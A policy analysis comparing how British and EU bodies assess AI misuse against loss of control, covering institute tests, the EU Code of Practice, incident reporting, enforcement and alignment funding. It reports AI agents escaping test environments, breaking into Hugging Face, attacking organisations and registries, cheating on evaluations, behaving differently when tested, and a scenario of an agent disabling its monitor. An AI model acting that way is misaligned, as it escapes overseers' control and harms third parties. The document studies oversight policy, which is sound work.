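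The detailed plans are more balanced. The autonomous systems team would investigate whether AI systems are aligned or contained well enough for their capabilities. To do this, researchers break a dangerous ability into the skills it requires, then test each skill separately in a simulated environment. The institute had used this approach to build a benchmark of 50 tasks on self-replication, which it believed covered this risk more thoroughly than any other test.

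These were still capability tests. Propensity tests were among the team's future objectives. The institute wanted to find out how inclined models are to preserve themselves, evade containment measures, or try to cause catastrophic harm. It noted the particular difficulty that a model might do such things only rarely.

A little arithmetic shows why that matters. Suppose that a model misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, and that testers run it 100 times. The chance that they see nothing wrong is

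0.999^100 ≈ 0.90

so nine times out of ten they would report a clean result. Once the model is in use and has carried out a million similar tasks, it will have misbehaved about 1,000 times. Capability tests do not suffer from this problem to the same degree, because one success in 100 attempts is enough to prove that a model can do something.

Misuse work was further along. The criminal misuse team already had a set of questions asking for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle money without alerting auditors. It reworded each question in many ways, gave the versions to a range of models, and had another model grade the replies as substantial help, insubstantial help or refusal. This is also a kind of propensity test, since it measures how readily a model complies. It is much easier to run than a test for hidden goals, because the tester supplies the bad intention and only has to check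 whether the model helps.

The agenda's second half, on solutions, instead gives more attention to misalignment. Of the three teams it describes, only the safeguards team works mainly against misuse. The control team studies how to prevent harm from AI systems whose goals may be wrong, concentrating on the systems that AI companies use internally. The alignment team looks for ways to stop models from attempting harm.

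The alignment team started with honesty because it reasoned that a system that hides information about safety cannot be trusted with anything else. An honest system could also help with further alignment research. The researchers first try to prove mathematically that if training has run its course, the model must have a certain property, such as giving honest answers. They then need theory and experiments to show that real training reaches that point.

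One candidate for such a process is debate, the idea Irving is best known for. Two AI systems argue against each other and a human judges the result, in the hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. A serious obstacle is that a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument so tangled that an honest opponent would need exponentially longer to refute it. The institute was optimistic about overcoming this obstacle. It also acknowledged that human judges make systematic errors, and that a method that keeps a model honest on average could still allow a disastrous lie in a single case.

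Kyle's promise proved more accurate about loss of control than about bias. The institute had worked on autonomy before the renaming and continued afterwards, devoting more staff time to alignment and control than any of the ministerial texts implied. The US Commerce Department, by contrast, mentioned neither autonomy nor loss of control when it renamed its own institute a month after the agenda came out.

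### From self-replication to misalignment tests

In December 2025, the AI Security Institute published its main findings from two years of testing in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report covers more than 30 systems and shows that the dangers of 2024 had grown quickly. It has a full chapter on loss of control, which it describes as a risk from models "behaving in unintended or unforeseen ways".

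| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below PhD-level experts (2022) | 60% above them |
| Cyber tasks at the level of an apprentice | Under 9% success (late 2023) | 50% |
| Software tasks that take an expert an hour or more | Under 5% success (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Self-replication tasks | Under 5% success (early 2023) | Over 60% |

To assess misuse, the institute had moved on from asking models questions to measuring whether they help people. In one study, non-experts with access to leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Some safeguards had improved. Testers needed ten minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across biological requests for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later, though they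 found one for every system they tested.

The self-replication figure comes from 11 of the 20 evaluations in the published benchmark. Models did better at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at copying themselves and staying in place. The institute cautioned that the tasks were simplified and that models would probably fail in real conditions. It had not seen any model try to replicate without being told to.

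The institute looked directly for sandbagging, in which a model does badly on a test on purpose, which could lead officials to underestimate it. It searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests for signs that a model had underperformed on purpose and found none. In a few cases, though, models detected that they were being tested and behaved differently. That makes the result less reassuring, and the institute accepted that its search could have missed some sandbagging.

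By then the propensity tests planned in May had begun. In November 2025 the institute reported on alignment tests of three Claude models, one of them before its release. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a dated list of its publications, shows how much this side of the programme grew in 2026:

- In March, researchers introduced a benchmark for whether agents can break out of the closed environments used for testing.
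- In April, they reported on whether recent models would sabotage research on AI safety, and on what makes models act against their users' intentions.
- In May, they examined whether AI systems will become harder to oversee.
- In July, they found cheating in all of their cyber capability evaluations.
- In September, they found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, took place in simulations.

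The last of these tests came after the institute's own incident in July 2026, but most of the programme predated it. For at least eight months before the incident, the institute had been studying what models would do without being asked. It had also been funding outside alignment research through its Alignment Project.

The institute listed 41 posts between January and late October 2026. Judging by their titles, about ten were mainly about misalignment or loss of control, about a dozen were mainly about misuse, and most of the rest concerned methods, partnerships or social effects. Posts are a crude measure of effort, and the institute keeps much of its work on biological and chemical weapons secret, so misuse probably makes up a larger share of its work than of its posts.

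The institute's public image has changed less than its work. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) listed its subjects as cyberthreats, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. The list left out misalignment, although the institute had reported a month earlier on models that might sabotage safety research. In *Our 2025 year in review*, the institute's director, Beaumont (2025), welcomed the "clearer, more focused remit" that came with the new name, but also counted a larger set of alignment tests among the year's achievements. The AI Security Institute's website gives its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The institute has over 100 technical staff, and its technical research includes evaluating risks to national security and public safety and working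 on solutions such as safeguards, alignment and control.

The way the UK institute describes itself matters outside Britain because other governments have copied it. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney told The Star that the institute had become a template, and Australia has since opened its own. Britain also helped found the international network of these institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A government following the February 2025 press release would build a centre to investigate criminals and hostile states, while one following the research agenda would also hire people to study whether models can be trusted when nobody is misusing them.

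The test results have so far led to advice rather than rules. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, officials use the findings to inform policy and their day-to-day dealings with AI companies. In October 2026 the institute also set out the technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need. The government founded the institute without regulatory powers, so it can only try to persuade companies to adopt these practices.

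## The EU rules on systemic risk

The European Union wrote its rules into a statute, which neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had done. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, but one chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Developers have had to follow that chapter since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

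These rules name loss of control as a risk, require the largest developers to assess it, and give fairly detailed guidance on how to do that. They therefore do not seem to put misuse first. They are weak on how a developer decides whether the risk is acceptable.

### What counts as a systemic risk

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Under Article 3 of the Act, a risk is systemic if it meets three conditions:

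- It is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale through the products that others build on the model.

The Act's *Recital 111*, an introductory paragraph reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models.

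The definition covers harm whether or not anyone intended it. A chemical attack planned with a model's help could qualify, and so could a break-in that a model carried out unprompted. But like the American definition of a dual-use foundation model, it starts from what a model can do, so it excludes a weak model with bad tendencies. This exclusion is reasonable for loss of control, because people can easily stop a weak model.

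Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. This is a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order, and the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would fall between the two. A developer whose model passes the EU threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold if they pose such a risk. The experts who later wrote guidance on these duties assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have to follow them.

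### Four duties and no named danger

Article 55 gives the developers of these models four duties:

1. Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it behave badly.
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use.
3. Keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.
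4. Protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyber-attacks.

Article 55 makes companies run tests and then reduce the risks they find, which no American or British measure of the period did. President Biden's order only made them report the results of any tests they had chosen to run. But Article 55 does not mention weapons or loss of control. Those dangers appear in the Act's preamble, which consists of 180 numbered recitals.

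The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists the dangers that a general-purpose model might pose. They sort roughly as follows.

| Kind of danger | Examples in recital 110 |
|---|---|
| Misuse | Intentional misuse in general, lower barriers to CBRN weapons, help with finding and exploiting software flaws, help with disinformation |
| Loss of control | Unintended problems of control, models that copy themselves, models that train other models |
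| Either | Major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, control of physical systems, a chain reaction affecting a whole city or field of activity |
| Other harms | Bias and discrimination, loss of privacy, the spread of illegal or false content |

Negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, about five weeks after the Bletchley summit, and evidently drew on the summit's declaration. The recital repeats the declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" word for word. It covers misuse in somewhat more detail, explaining how a model might help with weapons or hacking but not how control might fail. Still, it does not clearly prioritize either danger.

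A recital gives lawmakers' reasons for a rule but cannot create a duty by itself. In *Nilsson* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that a preamble has no binding legal force and that nobody can use it to depart from a law's provisions. Courts do, however, consult recitals when a provision is vague, and the term "systemic risk" is vague. The Commission could not fine a company for ignoring recital 110, but a company that claimed loss of control was not a systemic risk would have to explain why lawmakers listed it there.

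### The Code of Practice

Most of the detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts wrote for the Commission and published on 10 July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so the drafters knew the research on loss of control well.

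Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it meets its duties under Article 55, although following the Code is not conclusive proof. A company that does not sign has the same duties and must show compliance another way.

Developers who sign must look for systemic risks of many kinds, but they must always assess four, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains:

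- CBRN threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

The Code describes loss of control as the risk that people will lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists misalignment with human intent or values as a possible cause, along with deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to goal changes. The Code connects misalignment with loss of control more plainly than any American text of the period.

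The other three risks are mainly about models that help people do harm. They overlap slightly with misalignment, since a model could hack or manipulate on its own initiative, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. By a simple count, misuse still accounts for three of the four risks. The count matters less here than it would in a list of research topics, because a developer has to take each of the four risks through the whole process.

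The press release announcing the Code gave two examples of systemic risk besides harm to rights and safety in general: easier access to chemical or biological weapons and "loss of control over the model", as quoted by ASIS International, an association for security professionals. Five months earlier, the British government's announcement about its own institute had mentioned only the first kind of risk.

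### Guidance on how models behave

NIST's draft guidelines in the United States told developers to look for malicious users. The Code also tells them to examine what a model tends to do. Evaluations should cover the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", where affordances are the tools and access the model has. The evaluations must include open-ended tests to find unexpected behaviour.

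Several more specific provisions bear directly on misalignment:

- **Intended behaviour.** The developer must give the AI Office a specification of how it wants the model to behave, including which principles take priority when they conflict. Without such a record, it is hard to establish that a behaviour was unintended.
- **Deception.** The glossary's definition covers sandbagging by a model that notices a test.
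- **Written reasoning.** Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Outside evaluators should have access to this text, and a developer should tell the AI Office if it becomes harder for people to read.
- **Model organisms.** These are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a hidden goal, so that they can study it. The Code lists them among its suggested methods of evaluation.
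- **Side effects of training.** If a developer trains a model on examples of bad behaviour, the model may become harder to catch misbehaving later. The developer should disclose limits of this kind.
- **The model as an insider.** The security measures are supposed to guard against models that steal their own weights or sabotage the company's work, as well as against disloyal staff.

In early 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology had asked NIST for something like the last of these. Samwald and colleagues put it into a text that the leading developers signed.

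The "and/or" in the main instruction is a weakness because, read literally, it would let a developer assess a risk by the model's capabilities alone. The developer would still have to describe the model's propensities in its report to the AI Office, but that description could be brief and rest on little testing.

### One model, two risks

Suppose a company has signed the Code and is about to release an agent that can work alone on software for days. It trained the agent with 5 × 10^25 operations, so the presumption of systemic risk applies.

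The company first writes a framework that sets out its risk thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. While it develops the model, it runs quick automated tests at points it has chosen in advance. Before release, it must complete a full assessment of each risk.

**Identifying the risk.** CBRN and loss of control are automatically on the company's list of risks. The company writes scenarios of how each might lead to harm. In its CBRN scenario, a person with little training asks the agent for help whenever an experiment fails. In its loss-of-control scenario, staff use the agent to maintain the company's own computers, and the agent quietly disables the software that monitors it.

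The company then analyses the risk by gathering outside evidence, testing the model, working out how the harm would unfold, and estimating its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".

For CBRN, the company can run an uplift study of the type NIST described. For example, 50 novices might work with the agent on a safe substitute task while 50 others work without it. If 12 people in the first group and 5 in the second succeed, the agent makes success 2.4 times as likely. The company can use records of past attacks and interviews with biologists to help judge what this would mean outside the laboratory.

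The company can measure some abilities relevant to loss of control in much the same way. It might use the UK institute's self-replication tasks, or check whether the agent can escape a sealed test environment. Suppose the agent handles the early steps but fails against realistic defences.

The company also wants to know whether the agent would try. It puts the agent in 3,000 simulated situations where it could disable its monitor, and it never does. That sounds reassuring, but rare misbehaviour is easy to miss. If an agent misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row falls to 5% only when *p* is about 3/*n*. With 3,000 clean runs, the company can therefore be 95% confident only that the agent misbehaves less than about once in 1,000 opportunities. If the agent gets 10 million such opportunities a year, and other defences stop 99% of attempts, the results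 are still compatible with

10^7 × 10^−3 × 10^−2 = 100

successful attempts a year. Bringing this upper limit down to one would take about 300,000 clean runs. Even those would be weak evidence if the agent could tell the simulations from real work.

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the company compares its results with its own thresholds, which the Code calls tiers. For the four risks that every developer must assess, the tiers must be measurable and defined by capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. These tiers "may additionally incorporate model propensities", so a company can leave propensities out.

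Suppose an agent reaches the CBRN tier if it doubles a novice's chance of success, and the loss-of-control tier if it can disable monitoring that has realistic defences. The company's agent has passed the CBRN tier, so the company has to act. The agent has not reached the loss-of-control tier, so the company can accept that risk, and its 3,000 simulations need not affect the decision.

There is a good argument for basing the tiers on capabilities while models cannot escape even when instructed to. Their intentions then hardly matter, and ability is much easier to measure than intention. But OpenAI's models got out of a test environment in 2026. From then on, a capability tier could show only that a strong model is dangerous if it misbehaves, and developers also needed to know how often it misbehaves. Sandbagging would also make the capability test unreliable. Under the Code, developers are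 supposed to guard against sandbagging, but nobody has a reliable way to do it.

The Code lets a company use other criteria for some systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights, if capability tiers are unsuitable. Oddly, it requires tiers for loss of control, even though they leave out more about that risk than about the other three for which they are mandatory.

**Reducing the risk.** For CBRN, the company trains the agent to refuse dangerous requests, filters what users type, and limits some features to customers it has checked. It then repeats the assessment. If novices with the safeguarded agent do no better than the control group, and testers cannot easily get past the safeguards, the company has fair evidence that the measures worked.

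If a later version does reach the tier for loss of control, the company can restrict the agent's access, monitor its reasoning or train it further. Testing the restrictions is fairly straightforward, because staff can instruct the agent to attack them. It is much harder to tell whether the training worked, since the agent may have learned only to avoid getting caught.

The reporting rules require the same evidence for both risks. The company must explain to the AI Office why it considers each risk acceptable and what would change that judgment. Its report must include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, along with any reports by outside evaluators. The company must update the report at least every six months while the model remains among its most capable.

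If either risk is unacceptable, the company must not go on developing the model, release it or use it. As written, this covers models that a company uses only internally. According to the *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) by ALLAI, a Dutch group that works on responsible AI, the process also applies to decisions such as starting a large training run.

### Whose thresholds

The Code sets no numerical limit for any of the four risks, so each company chooses its own. But for CBRN, developers broadly agree on measuring how much a model helps people of a given skill level, so two companies' results are roughly comparable even if their limits differ.

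There is no such agreement on loss of control, and even its definition is unsettled. One developer might measure a model's ability to replicate itself, another its ability to sabotage safety research, and a third its ability to improve AI systems without human help. All three could comply with the Code, but the AI Office would learn little from their reports about which model was the most dangerous.

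Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, considers this a general weakness in the EU's approach. Developers decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification that would show these choices without dictating them. The classification would help most with loss of control, where the choices differ most. Common tests would help more than the classification, and the AI Office has awarded research contracts that may produce some.

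METR (2025) has published a sample framework that developers can adapt. It starts from the Code's four risks and lets a company add others. Such samples could make companies' frameworks more alike without a new rule, but they cannot settle which behaviours should stop a release.

### How the list changed

The AI Office invited companies, researchers and campaign groups to comment as the Code developed, and nearly 1,000 took part. The final version listed fewer risks than the first draft.

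| Danger | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Listed | Always assessed | Always assessed |
| CBRN | Listed | Always assessed | Always assessed |
| Loss of control | Listed | Always assessed | Always assessed |
| AI that automates AI research | Listed separately | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Listed, with disinformation | Always assessed, if harmful | Always assessed, if harmful |
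| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Optional | No longer named among the main risks, but developers must consider threats to fundamental rights |

Loss of control stayed on the list in every draft, and it became broader when the drafters moved automated AI research under it. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, an earlier sample based mainly on the third draft, already lists the same four risks as the final version.

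The dispute was mostly about discrimination and other harms to society. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, left the drafting process in 2025 because it thought the Code did too little to protect access to reliable information. Several members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act complained to the Commission that the third draft made assessing these societal harms voluntary. Critics in Britain had raised similar objections a few weeks earlier, when the government removed bias from its institute's remit.

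The final text partly accommodated them. A developer must now consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and decide which ones its model poses. But it can still conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk from its model, while it must treat loss of control as one.

Large American developers focused on other parts of the Code. Google and Meta said the drafts went beyond the Act, and Google objected in particular to the rules on copyright and outside testing. The US government also pressed the Commission to abandon the Code. The developers won a simpler text, with ten commitments on systemic risk in the final version, down from 16 in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

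The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty, and no major Chinese developer signed.

Recital 110 matters more for a company that stays out. Article 55 still applies to the company but does not specifically require it to assess loss of control. The Commission would have to argue that the general phrase "systemic risks" includes loss of control, relying mainly on the recital. The argument would be easier to make for CBRN weapons, since few companies would deny that a chemical attack threatens public safety.

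### What a company has to report

The Act's definition of a serious incident was written with ordinary products in mind. As quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), it covers incidents and malfunctions that lead to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. An AI agent that breaks into a company's computer systems, explores them and leaves might cause none of these.

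The Code fills part of this gap. It sets a deadline for each type of incident, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model's theft of its own weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

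The five-day category covers both people stealing a model and a model exfiltrating itself. The developer must also trace the root cause, including what the model produced and which safeguards failed. It must send updates every four weeks until the incident is over, then a final report within 60 days. The Commission later published a form for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

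OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in at Hugging Face, but it did not formally report another episode, which independent security researchers made public in September 2026. The researchers said that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims.

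A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not officially reported a security incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI had also not reported a case in which its agents turned a German-language website into a makeshift discussion forum for themselves. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI might be reading "serious incident" narrowly and noted that the law does not make clear how severe an incident has to be.

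A narrow reading is easier to defend for misuse than for misalignment. If a criminal tries to use a model and fails, the developer learns mostly about that criminal, whereas if a model oversteps its instructions without doing damage, every copy may have the same tendency. The forum on the German website probably did little harm to anyone, but it was evidence of how the agents behaved without supervision. The Code directs developers to consider near misses in their own assessments, but they need not report each one when it happens.

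Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that similar incidents in future might not have to be reported. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the British research centre GovAI, adds that EU rules do not require an independent investigation even after a developer reports an incident. The developer explains its own model's behaviour, and the AI Office has to decide whether to believe the explanation. California did worse in this case, since officials there said that the break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

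### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office helped companies prepare during the first year of the rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and request corrective measures. The Commission can restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

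On 31 July, two days before the new powers took effect, senior Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in that month, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had attacked three organisations.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed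 a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

In October it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the break-ins. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The security questions were about whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

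The EU's first known enforcement effort under these rules concerned misalignment at least as much as misuse, because no customer had asked for the attacks. The Commission's scientific advisers had warned Virkkunen that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives, and that many incidents may go unreported.

### Does the law reach into the laboratory?

The companies have a serious legal defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models were being tested when they attacked outsiders. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the dispute public, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a post on a small site that tracks AI incidents, summarises both sides' arguments.

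Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act plainly does not apply to testing and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say a company has put an agent into service if the agent escaped during development.

An unnamed Commission official answered that the AI Office would not police tests themselves, but that "the AI Act becomes enforceable" if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

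The Act's text partly supports each side. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this does little to help the Commission, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape hardly fits that definition. On the other hand, Article 55 requires developers to reduce risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use, and Recital 110 adds that systemic risks can arise "along the entire lifecycle of the model". It would be strange to require a company to manage the risks of development and then exempt everything that happens during development.

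One way to reconcile the provisions is to read the duty as starting once a company has a model with systemic risk on the market, and then covering that model's further development. This would include tests of a released model or a close variant, but might not include an entirely new model that had never left the company. The Code is based on a wider reading, under which developers should manage risk before release, but a voluntary code cannot extend the law.

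Whether the law applies before release matters more for misalignment than for misuse. A law that applies only from release would cover most misuse but not the best-known cases of misalignment, which happened in tests. If Scannell is right, the EU requires companies to assess loss of control but cannot punish them when it occurs in testing before release, where it has been most visible.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which would let the Commission act on the companies' precautions without treating the escape itself as an offence.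 A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

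## What public money paid for and what it left out

The Commission's investigators and the auditors under the White House accord can check a model's behaviour only with the tests that exist. Those tests depend on research that somebody has to pay for, so public spending helps to show how far governments acted on misalignment after naming it.

### What counts as misalignment funding

A programme counts as misalignment funding if its funders asked for research on a model's own goals or behaviour, or on how people can oversee it. A grant to study whether a chatbot deceives its developers counts, but not one to study whether it helps novices make weapons.

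The rule works for grants, because funders publish what they want from applicants, but it works badly for the institutes that test models, which seldom publish budgets by team. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year. It lists alignment, control and cyber misuse among its research areas, but doesn't publish how much it spends on each. If alignment and control received even a fifth of the money, they would get about £13 million a year, more than the American institute's whole budget.

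A missing figure can mean either that a government funded nothing or that it did not publish what it spent. Some programmes started too late to produce anything before models began breaking out of tests in 2026.

The sums below exclude the EU AI Office's research contracts, which could count as spending on either misuse or misalignment. They also exclude what American defence and energy agencies spend on testing models for weapons and cyber threats, which would mainly add to the misuse total.

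### Britain's institute, its small grants and ARIA

The British government gave its Frontier AI Taskforce an initial £100 million in 2023, and the institute that grew out of it has been well funded since. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that ministers allotted the institute £240 million in the June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years. At £66 million a year, that would last just over three and a half years.

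The institute also runs grant schemes for outside researchers. The first, for "systemic" safety, chose 20 projects on how AI might disrupt financial markets, healthcare, energy grids and similar systems. This is research on society's resilience, so it does not count.

The second scheme, the Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025 with £5 million. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* offered up to £200,000 per project and gave cyber-attacks and misuse as examples of suitable fields. The UK government presented the fund as a way to prevent misuse and protect critical systems from failure, so as described it does not count as alignment funding either. But the institute also welcomed other proposals on safe and secure AI, so some of the money may have gone to alignment.

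A different public body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), paid for the largest British programme that does count. ARIA, which backs ambitious and risky research, announced the £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes its teams as experts in subjects such as formal verification, the use of mathematics to prove that a system meets a written specification. Such proofs are a form of oversight, because they let people rely on a system without trusting its intentions. They would also catch ordinary faults, so the £59 million is not for misalignment alone.

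ARIA announced this programme before the institute changed its name, when the institute's published tests measured only capabilities and safeguards. The institute's work alone therefore gave an incomplete picture of British priorities.

### The Alignment Project

On 30 July 2025, five months after renaming the institute, Peter Kyle launched a fund of more than £15 million for alignment research. His February announcement about the institute had not mentioned alignment. In the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, he said that alignment had been "at the heart" of the institute's work "since day one".

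The fund clearly meets the counting rule. In the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, officials asked for ways to reduce the risks from "misaligned systems" and gave applicants two main questions:

1. How can people prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions, even when the systems attempt them?
2. How can people design AI systems that do not attempt such actions in the first place?

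The first question is about control and the second about alignment, and neither involves a malicious user.

Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and private investors offered venture capital for commercial ideas. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before experts reviewed them. It announced 60 winners in February 2026, when the fund had grown to £27 million. The average is

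£27 million / 60 = £450,000 per project

AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the winners, which show how varied the work is.

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system with two main components, one that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the exchange. The researchers train the checker to have as little agency as possible, because a system without goals has less reason to deceive. The field is small, and Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board.

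The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a project on incentives. Their field studies how rules and information affect people's choices, and they want to apply it to AI systems. One of their topics is memory. Unlike an employer, who can't make an employee forget something, a developer can decide what an AI system remembers, which may offer new ways to influence its behaviour.

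Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Standard procedures produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of the many possible solutions they will reach. Their method follows a known probability distribution, which should make the outcome more predictable. They will test whether this also lets developers steer training away from misaligned solutions.

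### Who paid for it

The £27 million is often described as British funding, but much of it came from elsewhere. The AI Security Institute names these backers:

| Kind of backer | Names |
|---|---|
| Public bodies | The UK institute, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), ARIA, and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes |
| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic |
| Charities, research bodies and investors | Schmidt Sciences, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Renaissance Philanthropy, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund and Sympatico Ventures |

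OpenAI gave £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is about a fifth of the £27 million total and almost half of the £12 million added in February 2026. The only other contribution with a published amount is Amazon's cloud credits, worth up to £5 million, and the announcements do not make clear whether the total includes them. At most about £21 million was public money, and the true figure must be lower because other companies and charities also contributed.

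OpenAI and Anthropic help pay for a fund run by the institute that tests their models. Heidy Khlaaf's worry about testers who depend on industry applies here, although the grants go to outside researchers, not the institute's testing teams. There is also a good case for the companies' contributions. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, argued that no organisation would solve the hardest problems alone and that independent teams should test different assumptions.

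The Alignment Project was large for its field even at the start. Its first £15 million was worth about $20 million. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, calculated that Open Philanthropy spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Open Philanthropy was the field's largest charitable funder and is also Transformer's main backer.

The Alignment Project is small compared with Britain's general spending on AI research. The UK government announced in *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* that UKRI, the country's main public research funder, had committed £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030. The project's total is 1.7% of that sum.

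The Alignment Project has also had only one funding round. In February 2026 ministers promised a second for the summer. By August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme that year but still expected to offer other academic grants.

### The October 2026 package

Ministers announced much larger sums for defence against weapons and hacking in October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four items under AI security:

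- £165 million for biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats
- £120 million more for the AI Security Institute
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy
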